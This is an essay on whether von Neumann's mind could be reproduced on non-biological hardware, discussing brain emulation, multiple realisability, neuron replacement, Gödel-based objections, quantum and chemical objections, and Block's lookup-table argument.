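# Could the mind of John von Neumann be reproduced on non-biological hardware with equal ability?

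## What it would mean to reproduce von Neumann's mind on other hardware

John von Neumann (1903–1957) was a Hungarian-American mathematician who also worked on quantum physics, economics, nuclear weapons and the design of early computers. Several of his colleagues thought he was the quickest thinker they had ever met, and writers on the limits of intelligence usually use him as their example of an exceptional human mind. The thought experiment asks whether a non-biological system, such as a computer, could do what his mind did. Von Neumann himself spent part of his last two years on an unfinished account of the brain that he hoped would also apply to machines.

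Equal ability means doing the same range of intellectual work to the same standard, with cost and speed stated separately. Treating speed separately is slightly awkward in von Neumann's case, because people who knew him tend to mention his speed first. But a machine that took a month to find a proof he found in an afternoon would still have done the same intellectual work.

### What he could do

The solid part of the record is von Neumann's published work. In *The Legend of John von Neumann* (1973), Paul Halmos, a mathematician who had been his assistant, counts over 150 papers, including about 60 in pure mathematics, 20 in physics and 60 in applied mathematics (with statistics, game theory and computing). At 20 von Neumann published the definition of ordinal numbers that mathematicians still use. His 1932 book put quantum mechanics on a precise mathematical footing. In 1928 he proved the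 minimax theorem, which shows that in a large class of two-player games each side has a strategy that caps its expected loss, so the rules alone settle the long-run result. His 1944 book with the economist Oskar Morgenstern applied that idea to economics. After about 1940 he worked mainly on shock waves, weather, bombs and electronic computers. Istrail and Marcus, in *Turing and von Neumann's Brains and their Computers*, suggest Poincaré, Hilbert and Kolmogorov as his possible equals and think his influence reached across more sciences than theirs.

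His knowledge had gaps, though. Halmos remembers him asking what a diagram on a blackboard was. It was the standard way of drawing a torus, which most graduate students knew, but von Neumann had never come across it. He was also weak in number theory.

The stories about von Neumann's raw mental power concern calculation, memory and speed. At six, he could reportedly divide one eight-digit number by another in his head. He could look at a column of the telephone directory and recite the names, addresses and numbers. When his own electronic computer was ready for its first test, he raced it on a small problem about powers of 2 and won. The mathematician George Pólya said that if he mentioned an unsolved problem in a lecture, von Neumann was likely to bring him the solution afterwards on a slip of paper.

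The best-known story is about a puzzle. Two cyclists start 20 miles apart and ride towards each other at 10 miles an hour, while a fly shuttles between their front wheels at 15 miles an hour until the wheels meet. How far does the fly travel? The quick way is to notice that the cyclists meet after an hour, so the fly covers 15 miles. The slow way is to add up the legs of its journey. The first leg takes 0.8 hours and covers 12 miles. By then the bicycles are 4 miles apart, a fifth of the original distance, so each leg is a fifth as long as the one before. The total is 12 + 2.4 + 0.48 + … = 12/(1 − 1/5) = 15 miles. Von Neumann gave the answer at once. The disappointed questioner said he must have known the trick. Von Neumann asked what trick, and said he had summed the series.

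### How far to trust the stories

All of this, apart from the papers, is anecdote, mostly from colleagues who admired him and spoke after his death. No intelligence-test score for him is known.

Several of the stories date back at least to Blair (1957), *Passing of a Great Mind*, a long article that *Life* magazine printed less than three weeks after von Neumann died. It includes the eight-digit division and the telephone directory, but names no witness for either. Halmos repeats them sixteen years later and warns that many such tales are "undocumented and unverifiable". Some of the stories changed as they were retold. Blair and Halmos both describe a joker who worked out a hard calculation in advance and then kept "beating" von Neumann to each step, but Blair says he was a friend at a party who had prepared for a week, while Halmos says he was a young scientist at an army proving ground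 who had prepared for less than a day. Accounts of von Neumann's childhood differ too, with Blair saying he had mastered college calculus by eight and Istrail and Marcus saying he started advanced calculus at 15.

*Life* also published the remark that people quote most, by Hans Bethe, who had directed the theoretical physics division at Los Alamos. He said he had sometimes wondered whether such a brain indicated "a species superior to that of man". A later version is stronger. Bethe says he "always thought" so on the jacket of Norman Macrae's biography, as transcribed in the mailing-list post *Biographies of Von Neumann. Was he a new species?*

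The claim of perfect recall comes from Herman Goldstine, who worked with von Neumann on computers. In his 1972 history, *The Computer from Pascal to von Neumann*, Goldstine wrote that von Neumann could read a book once and quote it word for word years later. To test this, Goldstine asked him to recite the opening of *A Tale of Two Cities*, and stopped him after ten or fifteen minutes. But Macrae reports that von Neumann had learned the opening of that novel by heart years earlier to improve his English. The recitation is still impressive, but it doesn't show that he could recall any book he had read. Blair reports that in the last autumn of von Neumann's life, his brother read Goethe's *Faust* aloud to him and von Neumann supplied the first lines of each new page from memory, but he may have learned that text by heart earlier too.

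In a 1966 Mathematical Association of America film described in *Herman Goldstine and the IAS Machine*, the physicist Edward Teller said that von Neumann used to talk to Teller's three-year-old son on the boy's own terms, and that he sometimes wondered whether von Neumann was doing much the same with everyone else. Eugene Wigner, a physicist who had known von Neumann since their schooldays in Budapest, wrote in memoirs excerpted in *On John von Neumann* that he had known Planck, Heisenberg, Dirac and Einstein, and that none of them had a mind "as quick and acute". But he added that Einstein's understanding was deeper and that von Neumann never produced anything as original as relativity. An unnamed member of the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, where von Neumann and Einstein worked, told Blair that von Neumann solved a problem either right away or not at all.

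Halmos does report one example that he witnessed and could roughly time. In a lecture, von Neumann mentioned four possible cases and paused to check that all of them occurred. Halmos and others in the audience, who knew the subject, needed perhaps ten seconds to check this, while von Neumann needed two. Being five times faster on an easy check falls far short of showing that he was a new species, but it is probably closer to the kind of evidence one would want. His papers are a safer basis for using him as the example than the story about the telephone directory.

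### Three things "reproduce" could mean

Reproducing von Neumann's mind could mean different things, which are easy to confuse. It could mean copying the man himself, including his memories, sense of humor and political opinions. It could mean making a new mind with the same kind of brain, which would have his aptitudes but none of his past, like an identical twin who grew up elsewhere. Or it could mean only matching his work, in which case any machine would do if its results were as good as his, however it got them.

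Physicists relied on an assumption called the ergodic hypothesis when they reasoned about the long-run average behaviour of systems such as gases. In 1931 the mathematician B. O. Koopman saw that one could state it precisely in terms of operators on Hilbert space, the infinite-dimensional geometry that von Neumann had already used for quantum mechanics. Soon afterwards von Neumann stated and proved what mathematicians now call the mean ergodic theorem. Suppose that a machine which knows only the mathematics of 1931 is given Koopman's paper and produces a correct proof of this theorem. If the aim was to produce work of von Neumann's standard, the machine has succeeded for this one theorem, because a proof's correctness doesn't depend on who wrote it. The machine might have tried ten million dead ends first, so it need not have anything like his brain, and it has none of his personal memories.

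The answers can also be reversed. A perfect copy of von Neumann as he was in late 1956, when cancer had damaged his thinking, would be a copy of the man but would probably prove no theorems. A new mind with his sort of brain, but without his teachers, might become a banker like his father instead of a mathematician.

### Substrate, architecture and level of detail

A substrate is the physical material that carries a mind or a computation, such as neurons or silicon chips. Architecture is how a system's parts are organised and what procedures they carry out. The fly puzzle shows that either can change while the other stays the same. A program that uses the shortcut and one that sums the series can run on the same chip and print the same answer, but their architectures differ. A person who sums the series with a pencil has the second program's architecture, at least for the arithmetic, on a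 very different substrate.

If the story is true, the shortcut program gives von Neumann's answer without following his working. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom formalized this kind of difference in 2008, in a roadmap for copying whole brains into software, and *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) restates it. A model simulates a system if, given the same inputs and starting conditions, it produces the same outputs, whether or not it reproduces their inner causes. It emulates the system if it produces those outputs by carrying out the same inner causal steps. Both definitions depend on the level of detail at which the model has to match the original. The series-summing program emulates von Neumann at the level of lines of arithmetic, but not at any finer level.

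A brain can be modelled at levels ranging from whole regions down to single molecules. Neurons, the cells that send out brief electrical pulses called spikes, are somewhere in the middle. A spike affects other neurons at junctions called synapses, and a connectome is a map of which neurons connect to which, and where. Zanichelli and colleagues grade models on seven scales. One runs from invented connections to a complete connectome with verified synapses, and another runs from no representation of time to steps of a microsecond or less. They call a model "whole brain" only if it includes at least 90 per cent of the neurons. They also set a minimum standard for counting a model as an emulation, but they add that meeting it does not make the model accurate. Accuracy is measured separately, by how well the model predicts the real brain's behaviour. They think only experiments can settle which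 details a faithful emulation needs.

Their example of a simulation is a language model, a program that learns statistical patterns in text, trained on one person's diary. It will imitate the writer's style and opinions convincingly. If someone asks about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will most likely invent one, whereas an emulation would either have the memory or report that it was missing. A diary holds far less information than it would take to determine the state of the writer's brain. The same is true of von Neumann's papers and letters, so it is very doubtful that anyone could recover his mind from them. This argument is much weaker against a machine that only has to do mathematics as well as he did, because such a machine can also learn from other people's mathematics and doesn't need his personal memories.

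### What people use the thought experiment for

In debates about machine intelligence, von Neumann is mostly used as a lower bound on how capable machines could be. He existed, so some arrangement of matter can do what he did, and anyone who thinks machines must fall short of that level needs to explain why the matter has to be alive. The argument leaves open how far a machine might surpass him, whether the usual alternatives to living tissue are good enough, and how to build such a machine.

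Some people go further. They assume von Neumann's brain was about ordinary in size and power use, yet did far more than most. They conclude that brains like ours must be capable of much more than we usually get from them, and that perhaps he was using a better procedure on ordinary hardware. I find this only partly plausible, because neither Blair nor Halmos reports any measurement of his brain, and a difference in its fine wiring would explain the facts equally well. His schooling may also explain them. In his teens he had a devoted mathematics teacher, László Rátz, and then lessons from the mathematicians Michael Fekete and Leopold Fejér. If they made much of the difference, he is evidence about education at least as much as about brains. The argument also depends on whether his brain was an ordinary human one. Bethe wondered whether it indicated a superior species, in which case it would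 be a poor guide to what ordinary brains can do. Halmos's view favors the argument, since he thought von Neumann's greatness was of "the human kind", a vastly greater amount of the clarity that everyone has now and then.

Anyone who had such a mind as software could also run a great many copies of it, and the number of copies might matter more than the ability of each.

None of these arguments depends on von Neumann's own brain being available to copy. Blair's article follows his illness closely, from the first pain in his shoulder to his months at Walter Reed Hospital, but mentions no preserved brain tissue, and neither does Halmos's. Even a sample from the day he died might have been a poor record of the mind that people remember. Teller, who visited him often, said in the 1966 film that the cancer had affected his brain, and Blair reports that in the hospital he could sometimes repeat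 conversations from twenty years before and at other times scarcely recognised the friend he had had them with. Unless a record of preserved tissue turns up, the literal copy is a hypothetical about someone like von Neumann whose brain could still be examined.

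## Why a brain's abilities might not depend on its material

Whether something other than living tissue could do what a brain does is a question about brains in general, so it doesn't depend on von Neumann's brain, which is probably gone. David Chalmers, an Australian philosopher of mind, has given one of the clearest arguments that something else could, and most objections to an artificial von Neumann are objections to one of that argument's premises.

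### The emulation argument

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, sets the argument out roughly like this:

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. Before long, we will be able to emulate this machine.
3. If we emulate it, there will be artificial intelligence.
4. So, unless something gets in the way, there will be artificial intelligence before long.

Chalmers uses "machine" to mean a complex system whose parts behave and interact according to laws. Every other organ of the body seems to be a machine in this sense, and he sees no reason to make an exception for the brain. Calling the brain a machine is a weaker claim than calling it a computer, because a windmill is also a machine in this sense but doesn't compute anything.

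Chalmers's case that we will be able to emulate the brain rests mainly on physics. If we can simulate the smallest physical processes as closely as we like, we can emulate anything built out of them, in the worst case particle by particle. He expects this "before long", by which he means within centuries, and he allows that a war, a loss of interest or a deliberate ban might prevent it. The thought experiment about von Neumann only asks whether such a copy is possible, so it doesn't need the timetable, and the premise is much easier to accept without it.

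The step from emulation to intelligence holds almost by definition. An emulation at least approximately reproduces the behaviour of the brain it copies, and Chalmers defines intelligence, for this argument, by behaviour alone. He does this to set aside the view of the philosophers John Searle and Ned Block that a system could behave just as we do without having a mind. They may be right, but such a system could still prove theorems.

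Chalmers defines artificial intelligence as a system at least as intelligent as an average human, but none of his reasons for the premises depends on the human being average. Von Neumann's brain also consisted of parts that obeyed physical laws, and even Bethe, who wondered about a superior species, didn't suggest otherwise. If we can simulate the physics of an ordinary brain, we can simulate the physics of his. And if an emulation behaves like the brain it copies, an emulation of his brain would do work as good as his. The argument's weak point is the word "approximate", because a rough copy might keep up an ordinary conversation but lose whatever made him exceptional. That risk depends on how exact the copy is, whatever it is made of.

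Improving an emulation only brings it closer to the original brain, so, as Chalmers notes, emulation alone isn't a way to get beyond human intelligence. A perfect emulation of an average brain would do average work, so the choice of brain matters.

Chalmers offers another argument, which doesn't involve copying a brain. Evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it too. One possible reply is that evolution needed enormous luck, and this reply is stronger for von Neumann than for humans in general because minds like his are so rare. But the luck was in finding such a brain, and engineers deliberately looking for one would rely on luck less.

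In June 2025 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave a much shorter version in a speech at the University of Toronto. The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever believes AI will shape everyone's life* reports his "one sentence summary" that our brains are computers made of living tissue, so a digital computer should be able to do whatever they do. This assumes more than Chalmers does. If the brain is a machine but not a computer, Sutskever's version fails, while Chalmers's argument still works for some other kind of artificial device.

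Chalmers thinks the most important remaining objection is that the brain isn't wholly mechanical. Something non-physical, such as consciousness, might push neurons around in ways that no emulation could reproduce. He has some sympathy for the idea that consciousness is non-physical, but he sees little evidence that it interferes with the brain like this. He doesn't consider the matter entirely settled.

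### The same ability in different materials

The emulation argument draws on an older idea called multiple realisability, the claim that one kind of mental state or capacity can exist in different physical materials. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* gives pain as the usual example. In the 1960s, some philosophers held that each kind of mental state was a particular kind of brain state. Hilary Putnam replied in 1967 that an octopus can presumably feel pain or hunger, although its nervous system is very different from ours. He thought it "overwhelmingly probable" that some psychological states have different physical bases in different creatures.

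Jerry Fodor extended the point in 1974 to sciences other than psychology. Economic laws about money hold whether people pay with coins, banknotes or cheques. No physical description would pick out everything that counts as money and nothing else. If psychology is like economics in this way, its laws could hold for things that have no neurons.

The octopus is weaker evidence than it looks. The notes to *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism* (Cao, 2022) credit William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale with the point that philosophers tend to describe pain very coarsely and brains very finely. Octopus and human brains have a lot in common if we describe them as coarsely as we describe pain, and octopus pain probably differs from human pain if we describe it as finely as we describe brains. Octopuses are also made of living cells, so they provide little evidence about silicon.

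The evidence is better for abilities. When von Neumann raced his computer on a problem about powers of 2, a brain and a set of vacuum tubes did the same calculation, which a clerk with a pencil could also have done. Some people conclude from cases like this that problem-solving must be multiply realisable, meaning that different materials can do it, because an answer is the same whether a person speaks it or a screen displays it. Cao objects that this shows only that the outputs can take different forms, and that the process might still need a particular material. She is right, but the same outputs are enough if the aim is only to match von Neumann's results.

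### Replacing the brain one neuron at a time

The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn described a different thought experiment in 1980, and Chalmers later worked it out in detail. Chalmers uses it mainly to argue about conscious experience, but it can also be used to argue about ability, which requires fewer assumptions.

Suppose that in 1930 a surgeon replaces one neuron in von Neumann's brain with an artificial part that responds to incoming signals by sending the same signals the neuron would have sent, at the same moments. The neighbouring neurons then behave as they would have with the original neuron, because everything that reaches them is the same. So do the neurons they act on and, eventually, the muscles he uses to speak and write, so von Neumann gives the same lecture he would have given without the surgery.

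Now the surgeon replaces another neuron, and then another. If no single replacement changes what von Neumann does, then replacing all of the roughly 86 billion neurons in his brain doesn't change it either. By 1931 no neurons are left. When Koopman's paper arrives, von Neumann's brain is a machine, and he still proves the mean ergodic theorem.

The part has to copy both the neuron's response at a given moment and the way the neuron changes with use, which is one of the ways brains learn. Cao suggests counting these internal changes among the neuron's outputs. A brain of parts that never changed might get through the afternoon's lecture but would have trouble learning from Koopman's paper.

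With that added, the conclusion follows almost trivially, and the only doubt is whether such a part could exist. Peter Godfrey-Smith, a philosopher who works on animal minds and the biology of nervous systems, thinks an exact match is impossible. In *Nervous Systems, Functionalism, and Artificial Minds* (2023), he points out that what a neuron does can be described in more or less detail, and that at a fine enough level any different material will behave differently. A signal will arrive a millisecond late, or two processes will be slightly out of step. These small differences add up as the surgeon replaces more neurons.

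Chalmers replies, in a passage Godfrey-Smith quotes, that real neurons are noisy, so even the original brain wouldn't do exactly the same thing twice. Its response to a given signal varies within a range, and a replacement's response only has to fall within that range. For cognitive abilities, Chalmers says, "a close approximation is as good as the real thing". Godfrey-Smith answers that this argument covers only one operation at a time, but neurons keep changing as a result of what they do, so the differences would compound over months.

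A copy of von Neumann on non-biological hardware would probably have different thoughts from the original, but they wouldn't have to be worse. Von Neumann himself would have had different thoughts in 1931 if he had slept badly one night in 1930, and he would have been just as good a mathematician. Similarly, two runs of a weather model that start with a tiny difference soon predict rain on different days, but both still predict cold winters. An equally able copy would need to reproduce the general patterns of his thinking, but not each particular thought.

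A copy built from slightly inaccurate parts works only if their errors aren't all in the same direction. Suppose a neuron adds up signals from 10,000 others, each replaced by an artificial part whose signal is off by a small amount *e*. If the errors are independent, and as likely to be too high as too low, they mostly cancel, and the total is typically off by about √10,000 × *e*, or 100*e*. If every part errs in the same direction, the total is off by 10,000*e*. A shared fault, such as parts that all learn a little too slowly, could ruin the copy even if nobody could detect it in a single part.

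Speed is also a problem for the surgeon. Each part has to fit inside the skull and keep up with the living neurons around it. Block, in a passage that Godfrey-Smith quotes, doubts that anything could simulate all of a neuron's mechanisms "in real time in a small space". Emulating the whole brain at once avoids this problem. If every simulated neuron runs a thousand times slower than a living one, the simulated neurons still stay in step with each other, and the copy takes a thousand times as long to reach the same proof. It couldn't keep up with a conversation, but the comparison of ability here doesn't include speed.

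### Gödel's theorem and the mathematician

Several people have thought that mathematics is a human activity that a machine can't match. The Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas argued for this in 1961, and the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument in two books, in 1989 and 1994. Both start from Kurt Gödel's first incompleteness theorem.

A formal system is a set of axioms and rules of proof that a machine could apply. For any formal system F that includes ordinary arithmetic, Gödel showed how to write a sentence G about whole numbers that is true exactly when F has no proof of G. If F is consistent, meaning that it never proves both a sentence and its opposite, then it can't prove G. If it did, it could also prove that a proof of G exists, and therefore that G is false, which would make F inconsistent. Since F has no proof of G, G is true.

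Lucas argues by contradiction. Suppose a machine can prove exactly what some mathematician can prove. Because the machine works mechanically, what it proves is what some formal system F proves. The mathematician can follow Gödel's reasoning about F and see that G is true, but F can't prove G. So the mathematician can establish something the machine can't, which contradicts the assumption. This works for any F, so no machine can prove exactly what the mathematician can.

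The standard reply is that the mathematician has only shown that *if* F is consistent, then G is true. F can prove that too. To drop the "if", the mathematician has to know that F is consistent, and according to Gödel's second theorem this is something that a consistent F can't prove about itself. (Von Neumann found the second theorem independently. He heard Gödel announce the first one in Königsberg in September 1930, wrote to him that November with the consequence he had found, and learned that Gödel had already got there.)

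A mathematician can probably know that a small system, like the usual axioms of arithmetic, is consistent, because he understands what the axioms are about. But Lucas's F has to contain everything that the mathematician would ever accept. If someone obtained F by describing his brain, it would fill libraries, and nobody could read through it and see that it was consistent. It might not even be consistent. Gottlob Frege, a careful logician, built his account of arithmetic on an axiom that he took to be a law of logic, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell wrote to him that it led to a contradiction. Putnam had already made the objection about consistency in 1960, against an earlier version of the argument.

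In a later version, Penrose tries to get around this. He assumes that mathematicians know that they are F and that F proves only truths, and he derives a contradiction. But we can easily avoid the contradiction by denying that they could know both things. Mathematicians could be machines without being able to tell exactly which machine they are, or whether it is always right.

An emulation of von Neumann wouldn't be much like Lucas's machine. It would update its simulated neurons by exact rules, but its output would include hunches, jokes and mistakes, as his did. Gödel's theorem doesn't stop such a machine from guessing that G is true, much as a person trusts axioms he can't prove consistent. Lucas's argument also concerns everything an ideal mathematician could prove in unlimited time, whereas von Neumann wrote about 150 papers. For any finite body of work, some program exists that prints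 it. Gödel's theorem therefore can't rule out a machine that produces the theorems he proved, though this doesn't help anyone find the program.

Chalmers argues instead that even if Lucas and Penrose are right that no ordinary computer can match a mathematician, the emulation argument doesn't require the copy to be an ordinary computer. Penrose believes that the brain is a physical mechanism that uses quantum processes no algorithm can capture. If so, an artificial device could presumably use the same processes. Penrose's view would rule out running von Neumann's mind as a program on an ordinary chip, but it wouldn't show that his mind needs biological material.

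### Quantum processes in the brain

In the 1990s Penrose and the anaesthesiologist Stuart Hameroff suggested that these quantum processes might take place in microtubules, hollow protein tubes that help neurons and other cells keep their shape and move material around inside them. They proposed that the proteins in these tubes enter quantum superpositions, in which they are in more than one state at once, and that the superpositions collapse in a way that no computer could calculate.

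The main difficulty is that contact with the surroundings easily destroys superpositions, a process called decoherence, and the inside of a brain is warm, wet and crowded. In 2000 the physicist Max Tegmark estimated that a superposition in a microtubule would last around 10⁻¹³ seconds. A spike takes about a thousandth of a second, roughly ten billion times as long, so the superposition would be gone before it could affect the spike.

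Hameroff, Scott Hagan and Jack Tuszyński replied in 2002 that Tegmark had analyzed a different kind of superposition from the one in their theory. Using their own assumptions, they calculated that the superposition would last between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴ seconds, which is at least a hundred million times longer than Tegmark's figure but at most a tenth of the length of a spike. To get a longer time, they had to assume that the cell shields its microtubules in various ways.

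Later experiments have given the theory some support. In 2024 Nathan Babcock, Philip Kurian and colleagues reported that networks of the amino acid tryptophan, which microtubules contain, show a collective quantum effect when they give off ultraviolet light, even at room temperature. The same year Sana Khan, Michael Wiest and colleagues gave rats a drug that stabilises microtubules and found that the rats took about a minute longer to pass out under an anaesthetic gas. The rat experiment suggests that microtubules are involved in anaesthesia, but the drug could have worked without any quantum effects. Neither experiment shows that microtubules carry out calculations, let alone ones that a computer can't do.

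Even if neurons were clearly shown to use quantum computing, an ordinary computer could still emulate them, because it can compute anything a quantum computer can, though it may take far longer. For such an emulation to be impossible, as Penrose argues, the brain would have to rely on new physics that no algorithm can simulate. Nobody has found such physics, and Chalmers's reply would still apply if someone did.

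### Chemistry and metabolism

A more ordinary objection, and probably a better one, is that brains depend on chemistry for more than the electrical signals neurons exchange. Cao gives many examples. Nitric oxide, a gas, affects neurons without passing through a synapse. Astrocytes, cells once thought only to support neurons, help to regulate synapses. ATP, the molecule that cells use to carry energy, also acts as a signal between them. She argues that the brain's signalling can't be separated from the chemistry that keeps its cells alive, because evolution built the signalling out of that chemistry. And the more jobs a part has to do at once, the fewer materials could do all of them.

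Godfrey-Smith also points to the slow electrical rhythms that spread across large areas of the brain. He describes experiments in which Bruno van Swinderen, Martyna Grabowska and colleagues showed fruit flies a large object and a small one that flickered at different rates. Normally a fly's brain activity followed the flicker of the large object, which flies tend to prefer. When the researchers used light to switch on a reward circuit in the fly's brain, linking the small object with reward, a rhythm of 20 to 30 cycles a second synchronized with the small object's flicker instead. If such rhythms also help to direct attention in people, a von Neumann built from artificial neurons that passed on the right spikes but contributed nothing to the rhythms might be unable to concentrate.

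The philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta gives the most developed form of the objection in *Neuromorphic Computing and Practical Medium Dependence* (2026). She calls a system practically independent of its medium if there is a formal description of it that accounts for everything the system has been observed to do and that people could feasibly run in a fundamentally different material. She thinks the brain fails this test whichever description we choose. Artificial neural networks are feasible to run, but they leave out the chemistry and so miss much of what the brain does. A description that included the molecules might miss nothing, but nobody could run it on the scale of a brain.

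She expects this because cells take a lot of resources to build and maintain, so brains had to evolve to get as much as they could out of them. She compares this to signalling with an arm. If only "up" and "down" count, the arm carries one bit of information. If the observer can distinguish 32 angles, it carries five bits, because 2⁵ = 32. But the richer code depends on how arms move, so it is harder to transfer to, say, a lamp that is either on or off. Brains, similarly, probably use whatever physical properties their cells happen to have.

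The philosopher Zoe Drayson has defended the opposite view. As Chirimuuta reports it, Drayson accepts that the physical properties of neurons affect how the brain computes, but says that computations are abstract by definition, so other materials could also carry them out. Chirimuuta replies that computers were designed to carry out abstract computations and brains were not. A neuroscientist's model is abstract only because it leaves things out, which doesn't show that the brain follows the model. This seems right, but the emulation argument only requires the brain's chemistry to follow laws that we can simulate, whether or not the brain is computing anything. Neither Cao nor Chirimuuta denies that the chemistry follows such laws. They object that the simulation would take an impossibly large amount of computation.

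Chirimuuta acknowledges that how much chemistry a copy would need is also an open question. She cites a 2018 study by Anton Arkhipov and colleagues, in which an extremely simplified model of a piece of visual cortex did surprisingly well compared with a more detailed one. The brain also keeps working while its chemistry constantly changes. In an earlier review, which Cao quotes, Chirimuuta compared the brain's stable patterns to the spiral of a tornado, which keeps its shape while the air moves through it. She suggested that the brain's material could be crucial to its functions even though other materials could also support them. If the patterns that matter for mathematics persist in the same way, a copy could leave out many molecules.

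It also isn't clear that silicon is the only alternative. In a 2024 book, Chirimuuta argued that anything with exactly the inputs and outputs of a neuron would have to be nearly a duplicate of one, and so nothing like the electronic parts in Chalmers's thought experiment. Brinz (2026), in *From Simulating to Duplicating the Brain*, tries to work out what a duplicate would be, starting with a simple model of a forest fire, a grid in which a burning tree ignites its neighbours. A laptop running the model only simulates the fire, but a chessboard covered in matches, placed so that each one lights its neighbours, duplicates it because the matches really burn and heat spreads between them.

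Applying this to an existing model of the brain, Brinz arrives at six requirements for a duplicate. It needs huge numbers of parts with the electrical properties of neurons and synapses, and the neuron-like parts must spike. It must work by moving ions, its synapses must respond to dopamine and enzymes, and they must be able to change over both short and long periods. Everything must also be connected in the right way. He thinks existing devices already meet each of these requirements separately, except perhaps the last. One computer under construction has up to ten million artificial neurons, about the number of neurons in a zebrafish. A silicon circuit from 1991 spikes much like a neuron in the cortex. Other researchers have built chips that work with ions, and in 2020 a group connected living cells to an artificial synapse that responds to their dopamine. Nobody has combined all of this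 in one device, and the last example still relied on living cells for the dopamine. But engineers are already reproducing these roles one by one, which makes it hard to maintain that no other material could play them. *Minds, machines, and molecules* makes a similar reply to Godfrey-Smith in a debate about sentience, pointing to artificial molecular machines that already have the fine-grained features he considers important.

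Matching von Neumann's work may not require duplicating his mind. We can use a laptop to predict which trees a forest fire will burn, even though the simulated fire produces no warmth. A proof is more like that prediction than like warmth, so a simulation of his brain might be enough to produce one.

The critics concede a fair amount. Godfrey-Smith says his argument doesn't rule out that a physically different system, even a computer of present-day design, could reproduce everything that matters much. Chirimuuta thinks human-like intelligence on digital hardware isn't feasible, but she allows that artificial networks may already have an "alien" form of intelligence. Cao is sceptical about reproducing an organism's whole mental life, but "agnostic, or even optimistic" about very specific abilities under restricted conditions. Those abilities might include proving a theorem from a given paper,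 but probably not deciding, over thirty years, which problems in mathematics, physics and economics were worth working on.

It seems possible in principle for a non-living system to have von Neumann's abilities if it copies his brain in enough detail. It might be enough to copy the neurons and their connections, or the copy might have to include individual molecules. "In principle" here includes machines that would be far too large or too slow to be practical.

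## When two minds count as functionally equivalent

A copy of von Neumann could match his outputs, the procedure that produces them, or the way the parts of his brain interact. How much detail the copy needs depends on which of these it has to match.

### Outputs, procedures and causes

Two systems are input-output equivalent if they give the same outputs, or the same distribution of outputs, for the same inputs, whatever happens inside them. They follow the same procedure if they also reach those outputs by the same steps. Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), gives an example of two procedures that lead to the same behaviour. A machine that draws conclusions from English sentences could store the sentences in English and use rules of inference for English. Another could translate each sentence into an artificial language of logic, which needs simpler rules but adds the work of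 translating. Both machines could draw the same conclusions. Block imagines Martians who behave just as we do but whose minds differ from ours in many choices like this one, and he thinks it would be crude chauvinism to deny that they were intelligent.

Having the same causal organisation is a stricter condition than following the same procedure. Two people might both solve the puzzle about the fly by adding up the legs of its journey, one keeping the running total in his head and the other writing it down. If the telephone rings halfway through, the first may forget his total, while the second still has his on paper. Two systems are functionally equivalent if their parts play the same causal roles, down to some stated level of detail. They then respond in the same way, at that level, to interruptions, tiredness and damage as well as to questions.

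A machine meant only to match von Neumann's results has to reproduce just the outputs that matter for his work. A new mind of the same kind would have to share his procedures, including the ones he used to learn, but it could have a different education. A copy of the man himself has to reproduce his causal organisation in enough detail to include his memories.

Reproducing von Neumann himself may not require more than matching his outputs. If a machine answered every possible question as he would, including questions about his childhood, no interview could tell the two apart. Block's paper argues against the idea that only outputs matter.

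### Block's lookup table

In 1950 Alan Turing proposed a test in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is the machine. Block describes a machine that would pass an hour-long version of this test without thinking. Claude Shannon and John McCarthy had sketched a similar machine in 1956.

A large team of programmers starts with every string of sentences that someone could type in an hour. They keep the strings in which every second sentence is a sensible reply to what came before. To make the replies convincing, they might choose the ones that Block's Aunt Bertha would give. When the judge types a sentence, the machine randomly picks a stored string that begins with it and prints that string's second sentence. When the judge answers, it picks a string that begins with all three sentences and prints the fourth, and so on until the hour is up.

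This machine replies sensibly to anything the judge types, but Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster" because the programmers did all the thinking beforehand. He compares it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The man's brilliant moves are no evidence that he is good at chess.

The programmers could write the replies von Neumann would give instead of Aunt Bertha's. If the judge then typed in Koopman's paper and asked what followed from it, the machine would print a proof of the mean ergodic theorem, because one of the programmers had already proved the theorem. So the machine could never be the first to find a proof, and building it would take a team that could already do everything von Neumann could.

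The table would also be far too big to build. With 30 symbols (the letters, a space and some punctuation), there are 30¹⁰⁰⁰, or roughly 10¹⁴⁷⁷, possible exchanges of 1,000 characters, which is about a minute of talk. The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms, so even if each atom could store a whole exchange, the table would need about 10¹³⁹⁷ such universes.

Most of those exchanges are gibberish, which the programmers could leave out if the judge promised to write ordinary English. English carries about one bit of information per character, because each letter is fairly predictable from the letters before it. That leaves about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ exchanges, or 10³⁰¹. Block also considers storing only one reply to each thing the judge might say. If the judge writes half of the characters, this cuts the number to about 2⁵⁰⁰, or 10¹⁵⁰, which is still far too many to store.

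Block knows this. He estimates that an hour's conversation would require 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings, assuming there are 10¹⁵ meaningful twenty-word sentences and the conversation contains a hundred of them. He replies that he is attacking a definition of intelligence, and that a conceivable counterexample is enough to refute a definition. This seems right, but people who want to know whether an actual machine is as able as von Neumann can ignore machines that can't exist.

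### What a machine's size tells us about its inside

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson points out in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) that because the table is finite, some program must produce the same outputs. So anyone who claims that no computer could pass Turing's test has to argue from limits on resources, such as time, memory and program length. They could claim, for example, that no program can be much more efficient than the table, whose size multiplies with every character added to the conversation. Aaronson sees no compelling evidence for this. The claim is false if the brain is itself an efficient machine, since people hold long conversations using about 10¹¹ neurons and 10¹⁴ synapses.

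Aaronson also reports a reply that several people have made to Searle, who argued that a program could pass the test without understanding anything. The reply is that a program small enough to exist can't store an answer for every conversation, so to explain how it passes, we have to suppose that it represents abstract concepts and can learn and reason. Aaronson finds the reply very interesting, but he is reluctant to say that a program could be conscious *because* it is compact. To judge ability, we only need to know whether the machine works out its answers or looks them up.

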